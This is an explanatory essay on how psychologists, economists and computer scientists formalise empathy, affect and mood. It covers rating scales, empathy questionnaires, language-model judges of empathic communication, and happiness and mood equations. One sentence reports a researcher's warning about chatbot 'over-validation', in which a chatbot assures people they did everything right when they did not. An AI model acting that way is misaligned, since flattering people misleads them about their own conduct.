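# Can formal models capture human empathy and feeling?

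## What empathy, affect and formal models are

Empathy is a general name for the abilities to recognize what others feel, share those feelings, and care about others' well-being. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have written equations and algorithms for each of these abilities. It is an open question whether these models preserve what makes empathy matter, and the answer may differ for each ability.

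An example helps to distinguish them. Ben has applied for a job. He values the job at 10, on a scale where getting nothing is 0, and puts his chance of getting it at 0.8, so the prospect is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him. The employer turns him down, and his friend Ana hears about it.

### What Ana may feel and know

Ana might simply catch Ben's mood. If he comes in gloomy and she becomes gloomy too, without noticing where her gloom came from, psychologists call this emotional contagion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of a newborn who cries when it hears another newborn cry, and who cannot yet properly tell itself from the other child.

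Affective sharing requires more. Ana feels something like Ben's disappointment, and she knows that the feeling began with him. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, restates a definition that she and Frédérique de Vignemont proposed earlier. It has four conditions: Ana is in an affective state, the state resembles Ben's, observing or imagining Ben's state caused it, and she knows that he is its source. Psychologists call this knowledge the self-other distinction. Without it there is only contagion, and the difference matters considerably in practice. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, whose work the Stanford entry summarises, described small children who react to another child's distress by running to their own mother or by offering the other child their own teddy bear. They begin to look for what would comfort the other child only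 after the middle of their second year.

The shared feeling must also be about the same thing. If Ana is downcast because Ben had promised to repay a loan out of his first salary, both are unhappy about the letter, but she is unhappy for herself.

Researchers disagree about how closely the two people's feelings must match. Suppose Ana hears of the rejection before Ben does, and feels sad for him while he is still cheerful. On a strict reading of the four conditions, she is not sharing his feeling, because he has no disappointment for hers to resemble. Hoffman would count her sadness as empathy, because he requires only that a person's feelings fit the other's situation better than her own. The choice of definition matters to a modeller because it determines the model's input, which is Ben's feeling under the strict definition and Ben's situation under Hoffman's.

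Cognitive empathy is working out what Ben feels, without necessarily feeling it. Ana can do this from the letter and the two numbers alone, or by imagination. *Empathy is not so perfect!*, an article on empathy in medicine, distinguishes imagining oneself in the other's situation from imagining being the other person. The two can give quite different results. If Ana would value the same job at only 3, imagining herself in Ben's situation gives a lost prospect of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, whereas imagining being Ben gives 8.

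Empathic concern is caring about Ben's welfare and being moved to improve it. Older writers, and some current ones, call it sympathy; Singer calls it compassion. Ana's feeling need not match Ben's, since she can be sorry for him while he is furious. According to the Stanford entry, recognizing with detachment that someone is in need may be enough to produce concern, while sharing their feelings may not produce it, as when nurses and others in the helping professions burn out. Sharing can also turn into personal distress, in which Ben's misery makes Ana feel bad, but not for him, and she may well prefer to leave the room.

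Some evidence suggests that sharing other people's feelings and working out their thoughts are separate abilities. Singer's group built a video task that measures both in the same participants and found no significant correlation between them, so people who share feelings strongly are not necessarily good at working out what others think. This is a reason to model the parts of empathy separately, although they tend to occur together in ordinary life. For example, a guest at the funeral of a friend's child shares the sadness in the room, imagines the parents' state of mind, feels sorry for them, and perhaps worries about the work waiting at home.

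### Affect, valence, arousal and emotion

Affect is the general term for feelings, moods and emotions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is, from drowsy to agitated. Quiet disappointment and fury both have negative valence but differ in arousal. Fear and anger can score alike on both measures, so valence and arousal are not always enough to distinguish emotions.

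Psychologists usually define an emotion as a fairly short episode about something in particular, here the letter. It tends to combine a feeling, bodily changes, an expression and an urge to act. Which emotion the letter sets off depends on Ben's appraisal, his evaluation of the event against his goals, expectations and control over it. If he believes the panel had already promised the post to an insider, he is likely to be angry. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. None of these terms captures what disappointment feels like to Ben, and philosophers disagree on whether any formula could.

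### From sympathy to empathy

The idea of empathy is older than the word. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume used "sympathy" in several senses, from the spread of moods to benevolence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* describes the mechanism he proposed for the central sense. Ana first forms an idea of Ben's disappointment from the way he expresses it. Her imagination then makes this idea more vivid until it becomes an actual feeling, fainter than his. Throughout, she conceives of the original passion as Ben's, so Hume's account already includes the self-other distinction.

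Adam Smith opened *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with a chapter on sympathy, in which he pointed out that we have no direct experience of what other people feel. Ana therefore has to imagine Ben's circumstances. Greiner's *1909*, an essay on how the word "empathy" entered English, notes that Smith denied that feelings jump from body to body and thought sympathy came from reflecting on the situation that causes them. Hume's account begins with Ben's expression, while Smith's begins with Ben's rejection, and the dispute over what counts as a match has changed little since.

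The word "empathy" comes from German aesthetics, where *Einfühlung* ("feeling into") meant the experience of finding life or movement in an object, such as the upward thrust of a column. Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) extended the idea to other people. He argued that when we see an angry face, we inwardly tend to imitate it, and because we don't notice this tendency, we seem to see the anger in the face itself.

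Edward Titchener, a British psychologist at Cornell University, translated *Einfühlung* as "empathy" in lectures he published in 1909. Lanzoni (2012) shows in *Empathy in Translation* that in his laboratory the word meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object. It did not yet include understanding other minds. In a later chapter, *Empathy's Translations* (2017), Lanzoni also credits James Ward at Cambridge with the translation, and finds the word in the journal *Mind* in October 1908. The earliest "empathy" she reports is an unrelated use from 1895, in a review of a German theory of brain energy, where it named a physical quantity in a formula.

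### What a formal model is

A formal model is a description in equations or an algorithm, exact enough to yield predictions. "People feel bad when their hopes fail" is not yet a formal model, because it does not specify how bad. A crude formal version would set Ben's feeling equal to what he got minus what he expected, 0 − 8 = −8. Modellers call this difference a prediction error. For a candidate who valued the job just as highly but gave herself only a 0.2 chance of getting it, the same rule yields 0 − 2 = −2. Had Ben got the job, it would yield 10 − 8 = 2. The rule therefore makes two predictions that an experiment could show to be false: rejection hurts Ben four times as much as it hurts the doubtful candidate, and four times as much as success would have pleased him.

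Models of the same thing can explain different aspects of it. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The first is the problem the system solves and why, the second is the procedure it uses, and the third is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In his example of a cash register, the problem is addition, the procedure might work on decimal or binary digits, and the machinery might consist of gears or circuits.

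Ana's problem is to tell from the news how Ben feels. Her procedure might be something like the subtraction above, recalling a rejection of her own, or inwardly imitating his face. Her machinery is a brain, and much of the neuroscience of empathy concerns this level. Singer reviews imaging studies in which people who knew that someone else was in pain showed activity in the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, regions that also respond to the unpleasantness of one's own pain. The areas that handle the sensory side of pain did not respond. This finding about machinery suggests that Ana's procedure uses her own capacity for suffering to register Ben's, but it has no bearing on whether −8 is the right answer. Conversely, the subtraction rule might predict people's ratings of their feelings very well even if the brain does no such subtraction.

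### What people value in empathy

Greiner quotes the psychologist C. Daniel Batson, who observed that people invoke empathy to answer two questions: how we know what others think and feel, and what leads us to respond. The things people value in empathy relate to both questions.

Empathy helps people predict others. If Ana reads Ben well, she will know not to joke about interviews tonight. Researchers can test how well someone does this by comparing an observer's guess with the other person's own report, and for this purpose only the guess's accuracy matters.

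Empathy also moves people to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the correlation between various measures of empathy and helpful behaviour as positive but weak. Batson's experiments made it plausible that some helpers really aim at the other person's good, though they could not exclude every selfish explanation, such as a helper's wish to spare herself bad memories. Sharing a feeling does not by itself seem to make people more likely to help, whereas perspective-taking and empathic concern are associated with cooperation and charitable giving. On this evidence, a model of helping has to represent concern accurately but could perhaps include little shared feeling.

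Empathy can also involve the other person's sense of being understood. The working definition of empathy in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes listening that lets the other person notice that someone has understood. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a counselling exchange in which a patient who is wary of exercise after a heart attack mentions being scared by pain. The counsellor answers that the pain reminds the patient of the heart attack. The patient presumably knew that already, so the only new information is that the counsellor understands it too. The benefit depends on the patient believing this, so a correct inference that the counsellor kept private would not provide it.

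Finally, empathy informs moral judgement, though this is its most contested merit. Hume considered sympathy a source of morality, but he saw that it weakens with distance and needs correction from an impartial point of view. Hoffman called empathy the "bedrock of morality". Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz object that it favours people who are near, attractive or similar to us, and Bloom adds that it focuses on one identifiable victim even when many people are at stake. Batson's own work supports them to a degree, since participants tended to give a better job, or a higher place in the queue for treatment, to someone they had come to sympathise with. If Ana had sat on the hiring panel, Ben's chances would probably have improved for reasons other than merit. The critics seem right that empathy alone does not keep people reliably fair. An accurate model of human empathy would therefore have to reproduce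 this favouritism, but there may be good reason to leave it out of a model meant to guide decisions.

### Three ways a model can lose something

People can mean quite different things when they say that a formula misses something about empathy. Often the formula lacks a variable that could be added. The rule that gave −8 has no place for the fact that Ben has been out of work for a year, but a modeller could add a term for it. Lahnala and colleagues found a similar omission in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Cognitive empathy was largely missing, and they propose defining it and building it in. Of 48 papers on empathy that they classified, 28 defined empathy vaguely, only by implication, or not at all. The most common way of evaluating a system, used in 19 papers, was a single rating of emotional empathy.

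A model can also contain the right variables in the wrong mathematical form. Suppose a person's response to Ben depends on his feeling, scored −8, and on how close they are to him, scored from 0 to 1. Ana scores 0.5 for closeness and a stranger scores 0. Adding the two numbers gives −7.5 for Ana and −8 for the stranger, so the stranger suffers more. Multiplying them gives −4 for Ana and 0 for the stranger, which at least puts the two in the right order. Adding more variables to the sum would not fix it, because the error is in how the terms are combined.

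The remaining objection is that a model of a feeling describes the feeling but isn't itself a feeling. Even if the variables are complete and the form is correct, a sheet of paper with the figure −8 on it is not disappointed on any view. This doesn't matter for predicting Ben, but it may matter a great deal if he wants someone to be sorry with him. No extra term or better equation would supply that. Whether anything else could depends on what disappointment is. If a state counts as disappointment because of its functional role (what causes it, and what it causes in turn), then a machine that ran the model might really be disappointed, provided one of its states played that role.

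## Measuring feelings and empathy with numbers

The subtraction rule scored disappointment at −8 for Ben and −2 for a candidate with little hope. To test the rule, a researcher has to get numbers from the two candidates, usually by asking them to rate how they feel. The kind of scale these ratings form determines whether they can confirm or refute the rule.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who comes second in a race may be a tenth of a second behind the winner or a full minute. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in what is measured, so the rise from 10°C to 15°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 25°C. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. Under the rule, rejection counts as hurting Ben four times as much as the other candidate. That comparison needs a ratio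 scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, here a point at which a person feels neither good nor bad.

Ratings of feelings are plausibly ordinal, since someone who answers 6 one week and 4 the next presumably feels worse. It is doubtful that the ratings show more than this order. Fabian et al. (2024) explain that the answers don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

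The size of the steps between answers matters when we take an average. Suppose two groups of ten people say how happy they are by choosing one of three answers.

| Answer | People in group A | People in group B | Score with equal steps | Score with a stretched top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretty happy | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Very happy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With equal steps between answers, group A averages 2.0 and group B averages 1.9. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it, group A still averages 2.0 but group B averages 2.2, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has changed an answer.

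In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) argue that nearly every comparison of average happiness is open to this objection. With three possible answers and no further assumptions, group A is certain to be happier only if nobody in A chose the lowest answer, nobody in B chose the highest, and the share of A choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one. The conditions are this strict because the highest and lowest answers have no outer limit, so a single member of B who answers "very happy" might be happier than everyone else by any amount.

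Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group. That doesn't settle the ranking either. Let group A have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.5. Now replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This stretches the top of the scale, more strongly the larger c is, and leaves everyone in the same order. A group with mean μ and variance σ² now has the average

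exp(cμ + ½c²σ²).

The average now depends on the variance, which favors the more spread-out group. The two averages are equal when c = 2(μA − μB)/(σB² − σA²), which here is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Group A has the higher average for any smaller c, and group B for any larger one. We cannot determine the right c from the survey answers, because they record only the order. If the happier group is also the more spread-out one, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking instead, so a reversal is impossible only when the variances are exactly equal.

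Bond and Lang then reworked nine well-known findings in an appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018). One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that some countries have grown richer without their people becoming happier. In American survey data from 1973 to 2006, higher national income went with slightly lower average happiness, but also with a smaller spread in happiness. Stretching the unhappy end of the scale, so that differences among the miserable count for more, makes the relation between income and average happiness positive once c, the strength of the stretch, reaches about 0.68. The relation becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when c reaches 2.25. Bond and Lang accept that some findings are harder to reverse than others, but they reversed all nine.

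Bond and Lang also raise a second problem: people may not use the scale in the same way. When a survey offers only three answers, researchers cannot tell whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, Bond and Lang could test the assumption that people share a standard, and they rejected it every time.

How much damage this does depends on how far people's use of scales departs from equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found only mild departures in an experiment. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for departures of that size. The signs of the estimates hardly ever changed, but the relative sizes of effects were unreliable. A June 2026 version of the paper again describes scale use as only mildly non-linear. If they are right, ratings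 can show whether rejected candidates who had high hopes feel worse than those who had low hopes, but not whether they feel four times as bad. Ratings can therefore test the direction of the subtraction rule but not its exact proportions.

### Whether feeling reports predict what people do

Nobody can check another person's feelings directly, but surveys can record whether people who are unhappy with a job or a partner later leave. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used annual surveys of the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, with about 700,000 observations in all. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health from 0 to 10 or, in Britain, from 1 to 7. The researchers then checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

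In nine of twelve comparisons (four kinds of action in three countries), the single satisfaction number predicted the action better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education, marital status and number of children. Many of the margins were tiny, though. For separations in Germany, the satisfaction model accounted for 15.4% of the variation and the other model for 15.1%. Both models also allowed for age, survey year and each person's general tendency to make such changes, so these percentages do not measure the contribution of satisfaction alone.

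Kaiser and Oswald's other main result is stronger. They compared people with themselves, asking whether someone who was less satisfied than usual was also more likely than usual to leave. In all three countries, the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. This method removes part of Bond and Lang's second problem. If Ben always answers one point lower than Ana would for the same feeling, that difference does not affect the result.

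The straight line does not show that the steps on the scale are equal. The graph would look just as straight if the steps near the top were larger and people's readiness to leave varied in a way that offset this. If we assume only that people leave more often when they are less satisfied, the results support the weaker conclusion that the numbers put levels of satisfaction in the right order. The hospital results are the hardest to interpret, since a doctor or relative often makes the decision and the researchers could not control for objective health. The questions also ask for an overall judgement of a job or a marriage, which may differ from how the person feels from day to day.

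Numerical ratings of feelings are still useful to a modeller. People give them readily (only about 2% declined), and the ratings help predict what people will do. Kaiser and Oswald admit that they don't know how people produce such useful numbers without a unit of measurement.

### Questionnaires and accuracy tasks

Empathy is harder to measure than satisfaction because it involves two people. The simplest method is to ask one of them. Mark Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire from the early 1980s, has four scales: perspective taking, fantasy, empathic concern and personal distress. Perspective taking is about cognitive empathy, and empathic concern is about caring. Fantasy is the tendency to imagine oneself as a character in a book or film, and personal distress is the discomfort that might make Ana leave the room. None of the four quite matches affective sharing. Adding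 the scores together would be a mistake because a person who panics at other people's misery could get the same total as one who understands it calmly and helps.

Other questionnaires ask how people feel on a particular occasion. One that Batson developed asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how sympathetic, tender, upset or worried they feel, among other emotions. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) describes how computer scientists have used it. In one data set, 403 people wrote 1,860 short essays about news stories in which someone or something had come to harm, and rated their own emotions. Researchers averaged the empathy items to get each essay's "true" empathy score, which programs then learned to predict. A program that does this perfectly is predicting what people report about themselves after reading the news.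 Lahnala and colleagues point out that a reader may feel upset for reasons unrelated to the victim's point of view.

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's guesses about another person's thoughts and feelings match that person's own report. The method does not rely on how empathic observers think they are. In one version, two people talk freely, and the researcher compares each person's guesses with the other's report. In the other, all observers judge the same material, so none has an easier person to read.

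A match can be scored by correlation or by average error, and the two can disagree. Suppose Ben rates his own distress at four points in a conversation as 2, 4, 6 and 8, and Ana guesses 1, 2, 3 and 4. Her guesses correlate perfectly with his ratings because they rise in proportion to them. But she is wrong by 2.5 points on average, and at the worst moment her guess is half his rating. Correlation ignores the stretching of the scale that troubles Bond and Lang. This is an advantage if Ana and Ben merely use the numbers differently, but a flaw if she really underestimates his distress.

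An accuracy task also treats the other person's report as the truth. If Ben is too proud to admit how bad he feels, Ana may lose points for recognizing it. Lahnala and colleagues note that errors can also come from the other person, who has to convey the situation clearly. A high score is evidence only of cognitive empathy. *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, match or exceed people's empathic accuracy using only the meaning of the words.

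Questionnaires are much cheaper to run than tasks, but an experiment on a related ability gives little reason to expect that people who call themselves empathic also perform well. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to support a chat partner who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. A language model played the partner, and another model scored the participants' messages for helpful behaviour, such as asking questions and acknowledging feelings, and for unhelpful behaviour, such as giving unwanted advice. Two questionnaires about the participants' general empathy accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in these scores. Participants' ratings of their own conversations also differed from the scoring model's. They said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood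 the partner in 87% of cases, and the scoring model's assessment matched in 9%.

Human judges tended to agree with the machine's scores, which one might otherwise reasonably distrust. When 150 judges were shown pairs of the conversations, they preferred the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the scores differed by five points and 93% if they differed by ten. A more serious limitation is that the scores measure what people expressed. A participant may have understood the partner perfectly and said something clumsy, so the experiment does not settle whether people who rate themselves highly on perspective taking are good at it. It may also matter that participants were comforting a program. Still, a modeller who wants to predict how well people comfort each other should not substitute a questionnaire for watching them do it.

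### What sensors can measure

Bodily measurements such as heart rate don't depend on a person's honesty or choice of words, as self-reports do. But researchers can use them to identify an emotion only if it has a bodily signature, a pattern that appears whenever the emotion occurs and seldom otherwise. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether anger, fear or sadness has one.

Suppose a wristband detects a racing heart in 80% of episodes of anger and 80% of episodes of fear. If Ben is equally likely to be angry or afraid, detecting a racing heart doesn't change the odds. If fear produced a racing heart only 40% of the time, the same reading would raise the probability of anger from a half to two thirds. That is useful, but a guess of anger would still be wrong one time in three. In both cases, the wristband might be an excellent measure of arousal. To identify the emotion, the researcher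 would have to add information about the situation, such as the letter Ben has just opened.

Calibrating physiological measures of feeling is also a problem. Kaiser and Oswald observe that anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain or bloodstream must first have assumed that people's reports of happiness mean something, because the researcher matched the signal to those reports. The same is true of empathy. Hasan and colleagues found that only three of 82 studies on detecting empathy automatically used physiological signals. The data set they describe consists of brain scans from 24 people with cocaine dependence. Its empathy scores come from a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, so a program trained on these data can only learn to predict questionnaire answers, however good the scanner is.

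### Empathy as a style of communication

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Matthew Groh of Northwestern University, measure what people write rather than their inner states. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* defines empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions, experiences and perspectives, with the goal of making them feel understood. It deliberately sets aside empathy as a trait. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, and Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) presents it as research on a skill that people can learn.

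The researchers took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support, 50 from each of four collections. Three experts, several hundred lay people and three language models rated them on a total of 21 questions, such as whether the supporter had given unwanted advice. The researchers measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. This weighting assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

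The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and the best-studied model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the lay raters. The comparison somewhat favored the models, because their instructions included a description of good empathic communication and three examples with the experts' scores, and because the three experts co-wrote the paper.

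Agreement also varied widely between questions. The most reliable items were about acts that anyone can point to in the text. Experts largely agreed, for example, on whether a supporter had explored the other person's experiences (0.76) or given practical advice (0.77). They agreed much less on whether a response communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29), which is the item closest to cognitive empathy and one of the least reliable.

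Lay raters were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive, while lay raters disagreed about whether it dismissed the partner's feelings, validated them, invited more detail or showed understanding. The experts are not obviously right in such cases. For six questions in one of the collections, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had described their problems. These agreed better with the lay raters (0.33) than with the experts (0.11). Politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings, as the researchers suspect. But if the goal is to make someone feel understood, that person's own rating is hard to dismiss, and an expert score that barely agrees with it is measuring something else, perhaps good technique.

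Defining empathy as a style of communication makes it observable and teachable, and lets researchers apply one standard to people and machines. In the later experiment with simulated chat partners, 21.6% of participants who received feedback from a language model improved reliably, compared with 2.9% of those who received none. The feedback coached participants on what to write and did not try to make them feel more.

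The definition leaves out whether the supporter feels anything, cares what happens next or has judged the situation correctly. Groh himself warns of "over-validation", in which a chatbot assures someone that they did everything right when they did not. If Ana writes to Ben that this must be awful and asks what the hardest part has been, she will score well even if she copied both sentences from a list. She will score badly for writing that he'll soon find something better, even if she cares enough about him to be bringing him dinner.

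## Equations for how a person feels from moment to moment

The subtraction rule covers a single event and ignores how Ben felt while he was still hoping. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) proposed an equation that addresses both shortcomings. They based it on reports from people who gambled for small sums and rated their happiness every few choices.

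### The happiness equation

Twenty-six volunteers lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One choice was between nothing and a gamble that would either win 65 pence or lose 36. The outcome of a gamble appeared after six seconds. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100 and treated as having equal steps. The equation for happiness after trial t is

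happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ,

where each sum runs over all the trials j up to and including t.

The constant w₀ is the person's baseline. CR is the certain reward, which counts only if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of a gamble the person chose, the average of its two outcomes, here 14.5 pence. RPE is the reward prediction error, here 50.5 pence for a win and −50.5 for a loss. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each of these affects happiness, and the researchers estimated them separately for each person. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces an event's influence with each later trial. It averaged 0.61, so an event had 61% of its original influence after one trial and 8% after five.

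Ben's application has no certain reward, so that term drops out. It also drops out in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which used a gambling task where the safe option always paid nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on expected value is 0.3 and the weight on prediction error is 0.5. Ben's expectation then raises his mood 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 above his baseline. The rejection adds 0.5 × (0 − 8) = −4, so he ends up 1.6 below baseline. If he had put his chance at 0.2, the result would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4, or 0.4 below baseline.

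Rejection still hurts Ben, the hopeful candidate, four times as much as the doubtful one, as it did under the subtraction rule, because with an outcome of zero the equation reduces to (0.3 − 0.5) × EV. Under this equation, though, hope is itself pleasant. Success would put Ben at 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 and the doubtful candidate at 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, so low expectations make the outcome more pleasant but the wait less pleasant.

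Rutledge and colleagues give another example. An airline that has to announce a one-hour delay could first announce a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. With Ben's weights, and counting each hour as −1, the warning contributes 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9 and the later good news contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the passengers end up slightly happier than if there had been no delay. The researchers acknowledge that this might have other bad consequences for the airline.

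### How well the equation fits

The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a volunteer's ratings on average, though the fit varied widely between people. All three weights tended to be positive, and the one on prediction error was larger than the one on expected value. Total earnings were a poor guide to happiness. The volunteers gained money over the session, but their average rating went from 60 to 54, a change that could easily be due to chance.

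Two smaller experiments addressed obvious doubts. In one, the researchers kept the running total on the screen throughout, and the pattern of weights was the same, which suggests that people weren't just reporting how much money they thought they had made. In the other, the researchers hid the outcomes of half the gambles. People were still happier after choosing a gamble with a good expected value, even if they never learned how it had turned out, which suggests that hope matters apart from the outcomes that follow it.

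The researchers then put a shorter version into a smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players made more than 200,000 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium later repeated the laboratory experiment under a plan registered in advance and mostly confirmed the results (*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, 2021).

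The pattern is therefore reliable, but the 47% figure somewhat overstates how well the equation predicts feelings, because the researchers had fitted the weights to the same ratings. When they used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in the other experiments, the equation typically explained about half as much of the variation (the medians were above 23%). Most of the variation remained unexplained, even though the task involved little besides gambling.

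The equation also measures time in trials, not hours. If every later event in Ben's week counted as a trial, five of them would shrink his −1.6 to about −0.14, so the rejection would barely affect his mood by lunchtime. A forgetting factor estimated from gambles of up to £3 presumably doesn't apply to a lost job.

### Whether happiness follows reward or learning

In most gambles, a pleasant surprise and a larger payment come together. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would pay if it won, an amount the computer set at random. Players had to learn from the results which car won more often. In a stable version, one car had an 80% chance of winning throughout, and in a volatile version, the car more likely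 to win changed every 20 races. The points affected which bet was best but did not help players predict the winner.

This allows for two kinds of prediction error. The reward prediction error depends on the points, while the probability prediction error is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the player's estimated chance of winning. Ben's probability prediction error would be 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, whether he valued the job at 10 or at 3.

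| Model of happiness | Variation explained, stable version | Variation explained, volatile version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction errors | 38% | 39% |
| Probability prediction errors | 50% | 44% |
| Probability prediction errors and estimated chance of winning | 58% | 62% |
| Recent wins and losses only | 57% | 63% |

The players took the points into account when they chose a car, but the points had little effect on how happy they were afterwards. This is good evidence against the idea that happiness always follows the size of the reward.

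The evidence is weaker for the other half of the paper's title, that happiness depends on learning. The last model in the table leaves out expectations and does about as well as the best of the others. A closer statistical comparison favoured the model with expectations in the stable version but did not clearly favour either model in the volatile one. The players also learned about three times as fast from each result when the favourite kept changing, but their happiness still reflected about the same number of past races. If happiness were closely tied to learning, that number might have changed too.

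A more cautious reading is that people liked winning, and liked it a little more when they had not expected it. Blain and Rutledge expect the size of rewards to matter again in tasks where people have to learn how large the rewards are. Ben, too, would presumably care which job he had lost.

### Mood as momentum

In these equations, events change how a person feels, but the feeling has no effect on how the person experiences the next event. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, added that influence. Their model goes through the same steps each time a reward arrives:

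1. Mood, a number m between −1 and 1, colours the reward r, so that the perceived reward is r × f^m.
2. The prediction error is the perceived reward minus the expected one.
3. The expectation moves part of the way towards the perceived reward.
4. Mood, which is a running average of recent prediction errors, is updated.

The constant f sets how strongly mood affects the perception of rewards. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is 1.2, a person perceives a reward of 10 as about 10.95 in a good mood (m = 0.5) and about 9.13 in an equally bad mood (m = −0.5).

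Eldar and Niv simulated an agent that received 500 rewards in a row, each exactly 10. With f at 1, the agent learned to expect 10 and its mood settled at neutral. With f at 1.2, mood could change how large a reward seemed by at most 20%, but the agent's mood never settled. Early pleasant surprises improved its mood, which made the rewards seem larger and pushed its expectation above 10. Once the expectation had caught up, the good mood faded and a reward of 10 became disappointing. Mood and expectation then fell together until 10 was a pleasant surprise again.

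The evidence that people work this way is weaker. Fifty-six participants learned which slot machines paid out most often, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a new set of machines. They then chose between old and new machines that paid equally often. Among participants whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods, winners preferred the machines they had learned about after the spin, and losers preferred the earlier ones. Participants with stable moods showed no such bias. The result appeared in two separate groups but only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in each. The mood the model inferred from a person's choices and outcomes had an average correlation of 0.31 with the feelings that person reported, which means it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those feelings.

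*Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, a study of people playing at home, bears on part of the theory. Patients with bipolar disorder had the least stable moods. Rewards raised happiness and losses lowered it in all the groups, and the size of this effect did not differ reliably between patients and healthy people. Stronger reactions to wins and losses therefore do not seem to explain the patients' unstable moods, although the study does not settle whether mood affects how people experience later rewards.

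*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) suggests why such a bias might be useful. Suppose an animal feeds on fruit and keeps a separate expectation for each tree. After heavy rain, all the trees bear more fruit, and correcting the expectations one tree at a time would be slow. Several pleasant surprises in a row improve the animal's mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations rise faster. On this account, mood represents momentum, meaning whether things in general are getting better or worse. The benefit depends on the sources of reward being connected. If three employers have turned Ben down for unrelated reasons, the rejections tell him nothing about a fourth job, but his low mood will still make it look worse than it is.

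### Reward as the relief of a bodily need

So far, the value of a reward has been an input. The researchers knew what a gamble paid, and Ben valued the job at 10. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) tries to derive the value from the state of the body. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computing that studies how to use rewards to learn which actions to take. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar to keep each near its ideal level, or set point.

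Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's drive D as its distance from all its set points together. To compute it, they raise each deviation to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. The reward of an outcome is then the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

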